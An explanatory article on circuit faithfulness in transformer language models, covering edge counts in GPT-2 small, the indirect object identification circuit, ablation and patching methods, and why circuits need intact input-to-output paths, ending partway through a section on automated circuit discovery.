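# Path preservation and the faithfulness of alternative circuits in transformer language models

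## Circuits in a transformer, and how they are tested

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines the internal parts of trained neural networks to work out which algorithms they run. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling nearly everything outside it. If the model still behaves as before, they call the circuit faithful.

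A task can have more than one faithful circuit. A different set of connections, about as large and in about the same layers, sometimes reproduces the behaviour equally well and sometimes fails. Whether it works may depend on path preservation, that is, on whether it keeps an unbroken chain of connections from the model's input to its output. Alternatively, the chain itself may matter little, and the result may depend on what information travels along it. The evidence is mostly indirect, because experiments that swap one circuit for another tend to change several things at once. Interpreting it requires a fairly exact understanding of what a connection in a transformer is and what a circuit test does to it.

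### The residual stream, heads and MLPs

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding at each position is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every later component reads from this stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. The stream carries information between components but does no processing itself. A component in layer 9 can read what a component in layer 2 added, as long as nothing in between has erased it.

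Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to get a set of weights that add up to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, and writes a transformed version of that sum into the residual stream at the current position. The query and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. This matters for circuits because an earlier component can influence a head through its query, its key or its value.

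The other components are the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each layer has one, placed after the heads. An MLP takes the stream at a single token position, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back at the same position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities.

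Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the logits are a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expands this sum for a toy model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, treating each head as a fixed linear map. The expansion has four terms, one for each path from the embedding to the output: directly, through the first head only, through the second head only, and through the first head and then the second.

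### The model as a graph

A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node, because every later node reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) also requires the subset to connect the inputs to the logits.

GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most circuit research, has a reported 32,491 edges. This number follows from its architecture, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

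The heads in layer 0 can read only the input embedding. Each of the 12 heads has three inputs (query, key and value), which gives 36 edges. The MLP in layer 0 reads the embedding and the 12 heads, which adds 13 more. In layer 1, each head input can read the embedding and the 13 nodes of layer 0, so the 36 head inputs have 14 sources each, or 36 × 14 = 504 edges. In general, a head input in layer *l* has 1 + 13*l* sources, and the MLP in that layer has 13(*l* + 1).

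| Reader | Edges in layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 11 | All 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 36(1 + 13*l*) | 36 | 504 | 972 | 5,184 | 31,320 |
| MLP, 13(*l* + 1) | 13 | 26 | 39 | 156 | 1,014 |
| Output | – | – | – | – | 157 |

The output has an incoming edge from the embedding and from each of the 156 heads and MLPs, which makes 157. Adding the 31,320 edges into heads and the 1,014 into MLPs gives a total of 32,491. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an independent count of 28,512 candidate edges from one head to another in the same model, which agrees with the largest part of this total. The other 2,808 edges into heads come from the embedding and the MLPs.

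The last three layers (9, 10 and 11) receive 14,577 of the edges, about 45 per cent, so edges drawn at random will mostly be late ones unless the researcher controls for layer. The total number of edges also depends on how nodes are defined. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position and counts roughly 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on short prompts.

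A transformer has far more paths than edges. Each layer's heads multiply the number of routes from the input by 37 (one route bypasses the heads and 36 go through them), and its MLP doubles the result, so twelve layers give 74¹² paths, or about 2.7 × 10²². Nobody tests these paths one at a time. Some methods do separate every path, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, judge them often intractable in practice, and most circuit research works with edges or whole nodes.

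### A worked case: indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts.

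One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and traced a similar procedure to 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
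| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to signal the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
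| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at "Mary" and push its logit down |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the regular name movers are missing |

One path through this circuit runs from the input to duplicate token head 3.0, to the value input of S-inhibition head 8.6, to the query input of name mover 9.9, and then to the logits. This path directs the name mover's attention. The name "Mary" reaches the name mover separately, through its value input.

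The negative name movers seem out of place in a circuit for producing the right answer, because they work against it. Wang and colleagues guessed that they limit the penalty when a confident prediction turns out wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more specific account, in which both heads lower the score of a token that the model already predicts and that has appeared earlier in the text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found heads of this type that instead helped with IOI, by lowering the score of the wrong name, in the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

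To find out what the four S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. When the replacement carried the right position for the first "John" but a random name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it carried the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong answer. Most of the useful information these heads transmit is therefore a position in the sentence. Both replacements left every connection in place, which is early evidence that preserving a circuit's paths may not preserve its behaviour.

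Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs in their main experiments on the 2022 circuit, so all twelve MLPs stayed in place whenever they tested it. In a side experiment, they knocked out every MLP after the first, and the logit difference fell to −1.1, which shows that the circuit's 26 heads depend considerably on the MLPs to do the task. Later comparisons with this circuit have the same limitation.

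### Testing a circuit, step by step

An edge-level test needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The clean prompt is an ordinary instance of the task, and the corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the feature that determines the answer. For example, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers.

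1. Run the intact model on the clean prompt and record its score.
2. Run the intact model on the corrupted prompt, record the score, and store the output of every node.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but build the input to each node edge by edge. An edge inside the circuit delivers what its source node has just computed. An excluded edge delivers the stored output from the corrupted run.

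Hanna and colleagues write the third step as a sum. The input to node *v* is

Σ [ *i*ₑ · *z*ᵤ + (1 − *i*ₑ) · *z*′ᵤ ]

over all edges *e* from an earlier node *u* to *v*, where *i*ₑ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, *z*ᵤ is the source's output in the current run and *z*′ᵤ its output in the corrupted run. With every edge included this is simply the clean run, and with none included it is the corrupted run.

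*z*ᵤ comes from the current run, not the clean one, so a kept edge passes on whatever its source computed from a partly corrupted input. If a circuit keeps the edge from name mover 9.9 to the logits but none of the edges into 9.9, that head receives only corrupted input and passes on only corrupted output. Keeping the edge then has no effect, which is why Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes before they score a circuit.

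Overwriting activations in this way is called activation patching. An ordinary transformer must be modified before individual edges can be patched, because all components at a given depth read the same residual stream. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) keeps a list of every earlier output instead of a running total, so that each component can receive its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals.

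One could instead run the corrupted prompt and patch clean activations into the circuit, but Miller and colleagues point out that this lets clean signal leak out through edges that are not in the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the edges under test, which is what one wants when the question is about paths.

A coarser test replaces the outputs of whole nodes. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way, knocking out heads at particular token positions and leaving every connection between the remaining heads intact. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that a list of nodes is not enough to distinguish two circuits that keep the same components but use different connections. Node-level results can still be evidence about whether a group of heads is sufficient, but they provide little evidence about which paths between the heads are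 needed for the task.

### What replaces the missing signal

Researchers use the word ablation for removing a signal, and there are three common ways to do it.

Zero ablation, which replaces the signal with a vector of zeros, is the simplest option and probably the worst. Later components may depend on the signal's average value as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

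Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set but keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

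Resampling ablation uses the signal from one other prompt, as in the three steps above. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach on real text. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that the other prompt, the counterfactual input, "defines the task to a large extent". Tigges and colleagues corrupt the IOI sentence by having Mary do the giving, which makes "John" the right answer, so the excluded edges carry signals that favor the wrong name for the original sentence. If a third person did the giving, those edges would only stop supporting the right name. Miller and colleagues showed that these choices can shift a single circuit's score considerably.

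### Scoring faithfulness

Wang and colleagues reported faithfulness as a plain difference. Their circuit fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it scored about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model. Later studies mostly use a normalised ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means it matches the full model. If the corrupted prompts favour neither name and score 0, a circuit that scores 3.10 gets (3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0) = 0.87. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer and score −3.56, the same circuit score gives 6.66 / 7.12 = 0.94. The second ratio is higher only because the corrupted score is lower, so ratios from studies with different corrupted prompts are not directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues replace the corrupted score in the formula with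 the score of an empty circuit, one with every component ablated. The two scores are equal when ablation resamples from the corrupted prompt, and the empty-circuit version also works for zero and mean ablation.

The ratio can exceed 1. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above that of the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 heads that, alone and under resampling, scored 0.89 on one kind of prompt, against 0.55 for the intact model. Mueller and colleagues use two metrics to separate high performance from closeness to the model. For both, they plot faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. The first metric is the area under that curve, which rewards high performance. The second is the area between the curve and the line at 1,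 which penalises any departure from the model, upward or downward. The second is the relevant one for judging whether an alternative circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

Conmy and colleagues use another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over the next token. With *P* the full model's distribution and *Q* the circuit's, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) · log [ *P*(token) / *Q*(token) ]

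averaged over prompts. Here 0 is a perfect match and larger is worse. If the full model gave "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The two kinds of score can disagree. A circuit that preserves the gap between "Mary" and "John" but moves most of the probability to "the" has a perfect logit difference and a poor KL divergence.

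In practice, researchers accept circuits that fall well short of the model's full performance. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent of that performance with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit shows what those parts of the model can support, but not how much the intact model depends on them. Wang and colleagues introduced two further criteria for this reason. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) draws the same distinction, separating performance when everything outside the circuit is patched from the damage done by patching the circuit itself.

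A circuit is complete if it includes everything in the model that contributes to the task. To test this, researchers remove the same set of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the two should still have similar scores whichever set is removed. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed, meaning that for each head, removing it clearly changes the score in at least one situation, perhaps with other heads already removed.

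Their own circuit did reasonably well on minimality, although some heads changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the original. It passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, where the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09. Tigges and colleagues note that the completeness test takes a lot of computation, that few people run it, and that no definitive method has replaced it. Most comparisons between circuits therefore measure only faithfulness.

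A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, though it was easier to show that the naive circuit was incomplete. The naive circuit was a subset of the larger one and kept heads from every stage of the procedure, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, so its success is perhaps unsurprising. It is harder to explain what a circuit with the same number of edges, but different ones, would have to keep from the original to score as well.

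## What it means for a path from input to output to be intact

Structural path preservation requires at least one unbroken chain of kept edges from the input embedding to the logits. This is the minimal condition, because without such a chain the prompt cannot affect the answer. Checking it requires only the graph, without running the model. Functional path preservation is stronger and requires that the kept chains still carry the information the task needs. Checking it requires running the model, because two chains of the same length through the same layers can carry very different information.

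"Path preservation" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established metric. The closest available definition is of a path itself, which *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) requires to be a connected sequence of components from the input embeddings to the logits. The paper adds that most methods rank edges one at a time, often without enforcing coherence along whole paths. Usage elsewhere is loose. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes a circuit as "a small path through the LLM", while *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" for any selected set of important components, connected or not, and judges the set only by its faithfulness.

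### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two heads in its first layer, H1 and H2, two in its second, H3 and H4, and no MLPs. If we treat each head as having a single input, to keep the graph small, the model has 13 edges: five from the input (one to each head and one to the output), four from first-layer heads to second-layer heads, and four from heads to the output.

Now compare three circuits of three edges each:

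- the H1–H3 circuit: In→H1, H1→H3, H3→Out
- the H2–H4 circuit: In→H2, H2→H4, H4→Out
- the broken circuit: In→H2, H1→H4, H3→Out

Each of the circuits has one edge from the input to the first layer, one between the layers, and one from the second layer to the output. In the broken circuit, these edges don't connect, because the first ends at H2, the second runs from H1 to H4, and the last starts at H3. A comparison that matched circuits only for size and layer would still treat them all as equivalent.

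Suppose a researcher runs the edge-level test on the broken circuit, so that all the excluded edges carry stored signals from the corrupted prompt.

1. H1 has lost its edge from the input. It receives the corrupted embedding and computes exactly what it computed in the corrupted run.
2. H2 receives the clean embedding and computes its clean output. No kept edge leaves H2, so every later component receives H2's stored corrupted output instead.
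3. H3 has no kept incoming edge at all, so its output is the corrupted one.
4. H4 keeps its edge from H1, but H1's current output is the same as its corrupted output. H4's output is therefore corrupted too.
5. The output node keeps its edge from H3, which delivers a corrupted signal, and all its other edges deliver stored corrupted signals.

| Component | H1–H3 circuit | H2–H4 circuit | Broken circuit |
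|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | clean | corrupted | corrupted |
| H2 | corrupted | clean | clean |
| H3 | mixed | corrupted | corrupted |
| H4 | corrupted | mixed | corrupted |
| Out | mixed | mixed | corrupted |

The logits are exactly those of the corrupted run, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0. None of this depends on what the heads compute.

The argument holds for a model of any depth, including one with MLPs and normalisation. A component's output can differ from its corrupted output only if a kept edge carries an input that already differs, and differences can start only at the clean embedding. If no chain of kept edges joins the embedding to the logits, the logits stay corrupted, however many edges the circuit has and however important each is in the full model. The result is slightly weaker with zero or mean ablation, because components can still compute something new from zeros or averages,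 so the score may differ a little from that of an empty circuit. The output still cannot depend on the particular names in the prompt, so it cannot vary with which name is right.

An edge-level circuit therefore needs an intact path to do the task, but having one is not enough. Suppose the heads are fixed linear maps, so that the logits are a sum over the model's nine paths (one direct, four through a single head, four through two heads), and that changing the prompt from corrupted to clean raises the logit difference by 4.0. If 3.2 of this arrives along In→H1→H3→Out and 0.1 along In→H2→H4→Out, the H1–H3 circuit has a faithfulness of 3.2/4.0 = 0.8 and the H2–H4 circuit has 0.1/4.0 = 0.025, although both are connected. A path's contribution can also be negative, as with the negative name movers, and then a connected circuit would score below the broken one.

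Trained models give similar results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model sees a sequence of words again and must copy the word that followed it the first time. They varied how common the words were. The edges that appeared under every condition formed a single connected subgraph, but on their own they recovered only 71.4 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 13.7 per cent in the largest. This subgraph was smaller than the full circuits, so the shortfall may come from having too few edges as much as from having the wrong ones.

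### Edge-level and source-level tests

A broken circuit is certain to score 0 only if the test is an edge-level one, which keeps the chosen edges and no others. Makou and colleagues contrast this with source-level evaluation, which they say most circuit studies use in some form. Its first step is to list the circuit's source nodes, meaning every node from which at least one chosen edge starts:

*V*_C = { *u* : the circuit contains an edge *u*→*v* for some *v* }

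The test then keeps every outgoing edge of every node in *V*_C, including unselected edges, and ablates only the edges that leave other nodes. This amounts to a node-level test of the source nodes.

In the two-layer model, the broken circuit has the sources In, H1 and H3. A source-level test keeps the five edges that leave In, the three that leave H1 and the one that leaves H3. These nine edges include In→H1, H1→H3 and H3→Out, which make up the whole H1–H3 circuit. The H1–H3 circuit has the same three sources, so the source-level test must give both circuits the same score. At edge level, the H1–H3 circuit might score 0.8, while the broken circuit must score 0.

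In real transformers, this kind of repair happens almost automatically, because the embedding feeds every component and the logits. Once a circuit contains one edge from the embedding, a source-level test keeps all of the embedding's edges, and every other source node gains a route from the input and a route to the output. In GPT-2 small, 445 of the 32,491 edges start at the embedding: 432 into heads, 12 into MLPs and one to the output. A random draw of 325 edges, or 1 per cent of the total, would include at least one of these 445 about 99 per cent of the time.

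At edge level the same random draw would usually fail. Each edge survives with probability 0.01, so a layer multiplies the expected number of kept routes by 1.36 for its heads and 1.01 for its MLP, and the final edge into the output must survive as well. The expected number of complete paths is

0.01 × (1.36 × 1.01)¹² ≈ 0.45

so more than half of such circuits contain no path whatever. A good source-level or node-level score is thus no evidence that the edges on a circuit's list join up. It can also be a poor guide to how well those edges perform, since Makou and colleagues measured source-level accuracy up to 85 percentage points above edge-level accuracy.

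Researchers can avoid broken circuits by assembling them only from complete input–output paths, as *MINAR* (2026) does. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* warns that taking only the highest-scoring components often leaves the embeddings unconnected to the logits.

### Counting the paths

The figure of 74¹² paths for GPT-2 small comes from counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. If each head had a single input, as in the two-layer example, each layer would multiply the number of paths by 13 × 2 = 26. The total would be 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, roughly 280,000 times smaller than 74¹².

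Papers differ on whether an attention head's query, key and value inputs get separate edges. Bhaskar and colleagues separate them. Makou and colleagues report 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, which has the same 12 layers of 12 heads as GPT-2 small, and this is the count when each head has a single input. In such a graph, a kept edge supplies the query, key and value together. A circuit cannot keep a head's value input from a source while losing its query input from the same source, so the graph cannot show this kind of damage to a path.

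The total of 74¹² paths is also a little misleading, because a circuit that drops nearly all of them may still keep most of the computation. A path picked at random goes through roughly 18 components, with a head in nearly every layer and about half of the MLPs. Only 444 paths go through a single component, yet short paths tend to matter most. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) cites earlier work on networks with residual streams in which a small set of fairly shallow paths often contributed most of the effect.

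### How a connected path can lose its information

The information a path must carry depends partly on the corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the token positions from this edge. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so under resampling a circuit can leave the edge out without becoming less faithful. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit then has to include the edge.

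Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continued with another number with probability 88.1 per cent. When they replaced the signal from head 5.6 with one computed from a noisy version of the prompt, the probability fell to 82.5 per cent. When the replacement came from the same sentence with a different number, the probability stayed at 88.0 per cent. They speculate that the head helps to signal that the word before the hyphen is a number, but not which number. If so, whether a circuit for this task needs the path through head 5.6 depends on what the researcher corrupts.

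A head with an intact value input can still copy from the wrong place if its query or key input is missing. In the IOI circuit, the name movers copy almost anything they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens over 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The circuit gets the right answer because the name movers attend to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues patched only the signals from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, attention moved from "Mary" towards the first "John". The path from "Mary" through the value inputs to the logits was still there, but so was an equally good path from "John". A circuit that kept the value paths but lost the query paths would still be connected and output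 names, but it would have little to favour the correct one.

Keys can fail in the same way. An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, A. It can do this because a previous token head has already written "the token before this one was A" at the position after that earlier occurrence. This information reaches the induction head through its key input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit, as the strongest writer to the keys of every induction head it identified in GPT-2. Without the key edge, an induction head still has a value to copy but lacks the information it needs to find the right token.

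Giving an attention head its proper query can take many edges. Conmy and colleagues converted a published circuit for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, into a list of edges. The connections that compute the queries of the circuit's middle-layer heads would have made up more than half of the list, so as a compromise they kept only those from early MLPs. The resulting circuit has 262 edges and reached a probability difference of 72 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the full model. The simplified queries may explain some of that gap, but the circuit also leaves out the connections between heads in the same group.

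A path can break when a circuit keeps the right head at the wrong token position. Circuit diagrams usually show each head once, but a head runs at every position in the sentence. In the IOI circuit, duplicate token head 3.0 works at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read mostly from that position, with an average attention weight of 0.51. A circuit that kept head 3.0 at the first "John" instead would have the same heads and the same arrows between them. But the head would have no earlier "John" to find, and the S-inhibition heads would read a corrupted signal at the second "John". A graph without positions cannot represent this error, so the path looks intact.

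When Wang and colleagues traced the effect of one head on another, they let the signal travel through any MLPs in between, but not through other heads. Their diagram omits these MLPs, so an arrow between two heads can stand for several paths. Between head 3.0 and head 8.6 there are five MLPs, those of layers 3 to 7, and the signal can go through or around each one, which gives 2⁵ = 32 paths. The whole route from the input through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 to the logits includes all twelve MLPs, so this sequence of heads stands for 2¹² = 4,096 paths. A circuit that keeps only the direct edges between heads keeps just one of them.

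The other 4,095 paths might all be negligible. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP except the first and the model still performed well. But the model fails when all eleven later MLPs are missing, so together they must do something the task requires. That could be work done along the bundled paths or background processing that the heads rely on more generally.

### Path patching

Edge-level tests cannot always separate paths that pass through the same head. Suppose a middle head M reads from two earlier heads, A and B, and two later heads, X and Y, read from M. A circuit that keeps all four edges keeps four paths through M: A to X, A to Y, B to X and B to Y. A researcher may believe that only the paths from A to X and from B to Y matter, but cannot specify just those two by choosing edges, because M sends the same output to both X and Y. This problem first arises with three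 layers. In the two-layer example, every set of paths corresponds to some set of edges.

Path patching solves it by copying components. Wang and colleagues introduced an early form that patches the paths from one head to a chosen set of later components, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. They illustrate the method with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add their output to a residual stream:

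*G*(*x*) = *f*₁( *f*₀(*x*) + *x* ) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path. An operation they call Treeify gives every appearance its own copy:

*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁( *f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂ ) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

With the same prompt in all four places, the output is the same as the original network's. To test the claim that *f*₁ does not use what *f*₀ computes, one replaces *x*₃ with a different prompt and leaves the other three alone. If the claim is right, the output should not change. In the example with the middle head, the tree has separate copies of M for X and for Y, so one copy can receive a clean signal from A while the other receives a clean signal from B.

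To score a set of paths, they measure how far the output moves on average when every other path receives the replacement prompt, and compare this with how far it moves when all paths receive it:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the chosen paths kept) / (average change with no paths kept)

They tried this on induction in a small model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. By inspecting attention patterns, they had identified one previous token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Their initial hypothesis was the standard mechanism, in which the induction heads' value and query inputs receive tokens directly from the embedding, and their key input receives information through the previous token head. All other paths into the induction heads were given text from an unrelated passage, while paths that avoided the induction heads kept the original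 text.

| Paths kept into the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens by way of all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also each earlier token's own path to the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The textbook mechanism provides an intact path to each of the three inputs, yet it explains little more than a quarter of the effect. The largest single-step improvement in the table, 20 percentage points, came mainly from tokens that the hypothesis already included. Some first-layer heads attend to the current token and write a transformed version of it into the stream, and the induction heads evidently use this version alongside the original. The last step reflects a different behaviour, in which one of the induction heads also copies words that are likely to recur,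 whether or not the preceding words match. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports much the same about another small model, whose induction heads use various paths besides those from the previous token heads and the embeddings.

Each refinement also added paths, so the experiment does not separate the effect of carrying the right information from the effect of having more connections. The measure is also harsh, because it takes the absolute change in loss at every token of ordinary web text. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in an average logit difference, so the 28.2 per cent here is not comparable with the IOI circuit's 87 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also stress that the method tests whether a set of paths is sufficient. If a model's output were decided by a majority vote among identical components, any set of paths that included a majority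 would explain all of the model's behaviour, even if it left out the other components.

### The IOI circuit under a path-level test

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the same kind of tree, but its hypotheses can specify what information a component carries as well as which paths matter. The test then swaps in any prompt that should leave that information unchanged. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis specifies only the paths.

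Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later used causal scrubbing to test it. Paths in the circuit received the original sentence. All other paths received a sentence from the same template with different names for the subject and the indirect object. One name still occurred twice in the replacement, so the excluded paths kept the information that a name was repeated but lost the identity of that name.

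In the first version of the test, Variengien allowed every MLP along the circuit's paths but only the circuit's own attention heads, and confined each head to the inputs and token positions in the published diagram. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50 per cent of the full model's. The second version allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. To compensate, it placed fewer restrictions on the start of the circuit, where any head or MLP could contribute to, for example, the queries of the S-inhibition heads and the keys of the duplicate token heads. The average fell to 0.83, or 22 per cent.

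The scores varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 in both versions. Over about 100 prompts, that gives each average an uncertainty of about 0.2, too little to explain the drop from 1.85 to 0.83. The most likely explanation is that the MLPs between the heads carry a substantial part of the signal, though the second version also restricted what the name movers' keys and values could receive.

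It is less clear why the first version gave 50 per cent when the original node-level test gave 87. Variengien offered two reasons. The first is that resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task. The second is that the node-level test let the name movers read the output of the induction heads directly, through a connection that the circuit diagram does not include and the path-level test removes. Miller and colleagues provide some evidence that the missing connections are not the whole explanation. They tested the same circuit at edge level, with mean ablation and the specified token positions, and the median score rose to well over 100 per cent of the model's logit difference. So cutting the unlisted edges does not always lower the score, and the switch to resampling probably accounts for a good part of the fall to 50 per cent. Variengien still thought the circuit was one of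 the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but concluded that many more paths matter and that nobody has a good way to describe them succinctly.

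## How circuits are found, and whether the methods keep paths intact

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, but the search has since been automated. Each automated method looks for a small set of edges that keeps the model's output nearly the same when all the other edges are corrupted. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, so every method has to take shortcuts. Those shortcuts determine whether the edges it returns form paths from input to output.

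### Cutting edges backwards from the output

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It starts with the whole model and cuts edges, beginning at the output.

1. Take the output node and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how far the output moves from the full model's, usually by KL divergence.
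3. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, cut the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing every edge into the node, move back to the next node and repeat until the search reaches the input.

This procedure guarantees that every edge ACDC keeps has a route to the output, but not that it has a route from the input. ACDC tests all the edges leaving a component before it tests the edges entering it. If it has cut every outgoing edge, corrupting an incoming edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC cuts that edge too.

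ACDC may keep an edge that has no route from the input. Suppose it keeps the edge from a layer 11 head to the output because that edge carries a useful signal. The head has 432 incoming edges, and if its signal is the sum of many small contributions, each contribution may fall below the threshold. ACDC could then cut the incoming edges one after another and keep an outgoing edge that delivers only a corrupted signal.

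Bhaskar and colleagues object that testing edges one at a time misses interactions between them. They also point out that ACDC is impractical for a model with millions of edges, because the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of edges.

### Scoring edges with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these separate tests with an estimate for every edge at once. The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

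(*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥ*L*

where *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*. The loss is usually the task score with its sign reversed. The first factor is how far the input of *v* would move if the edge were corrupted, and the second is how fast the loss changes as that input moves, so their product estimates the damage. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole model.

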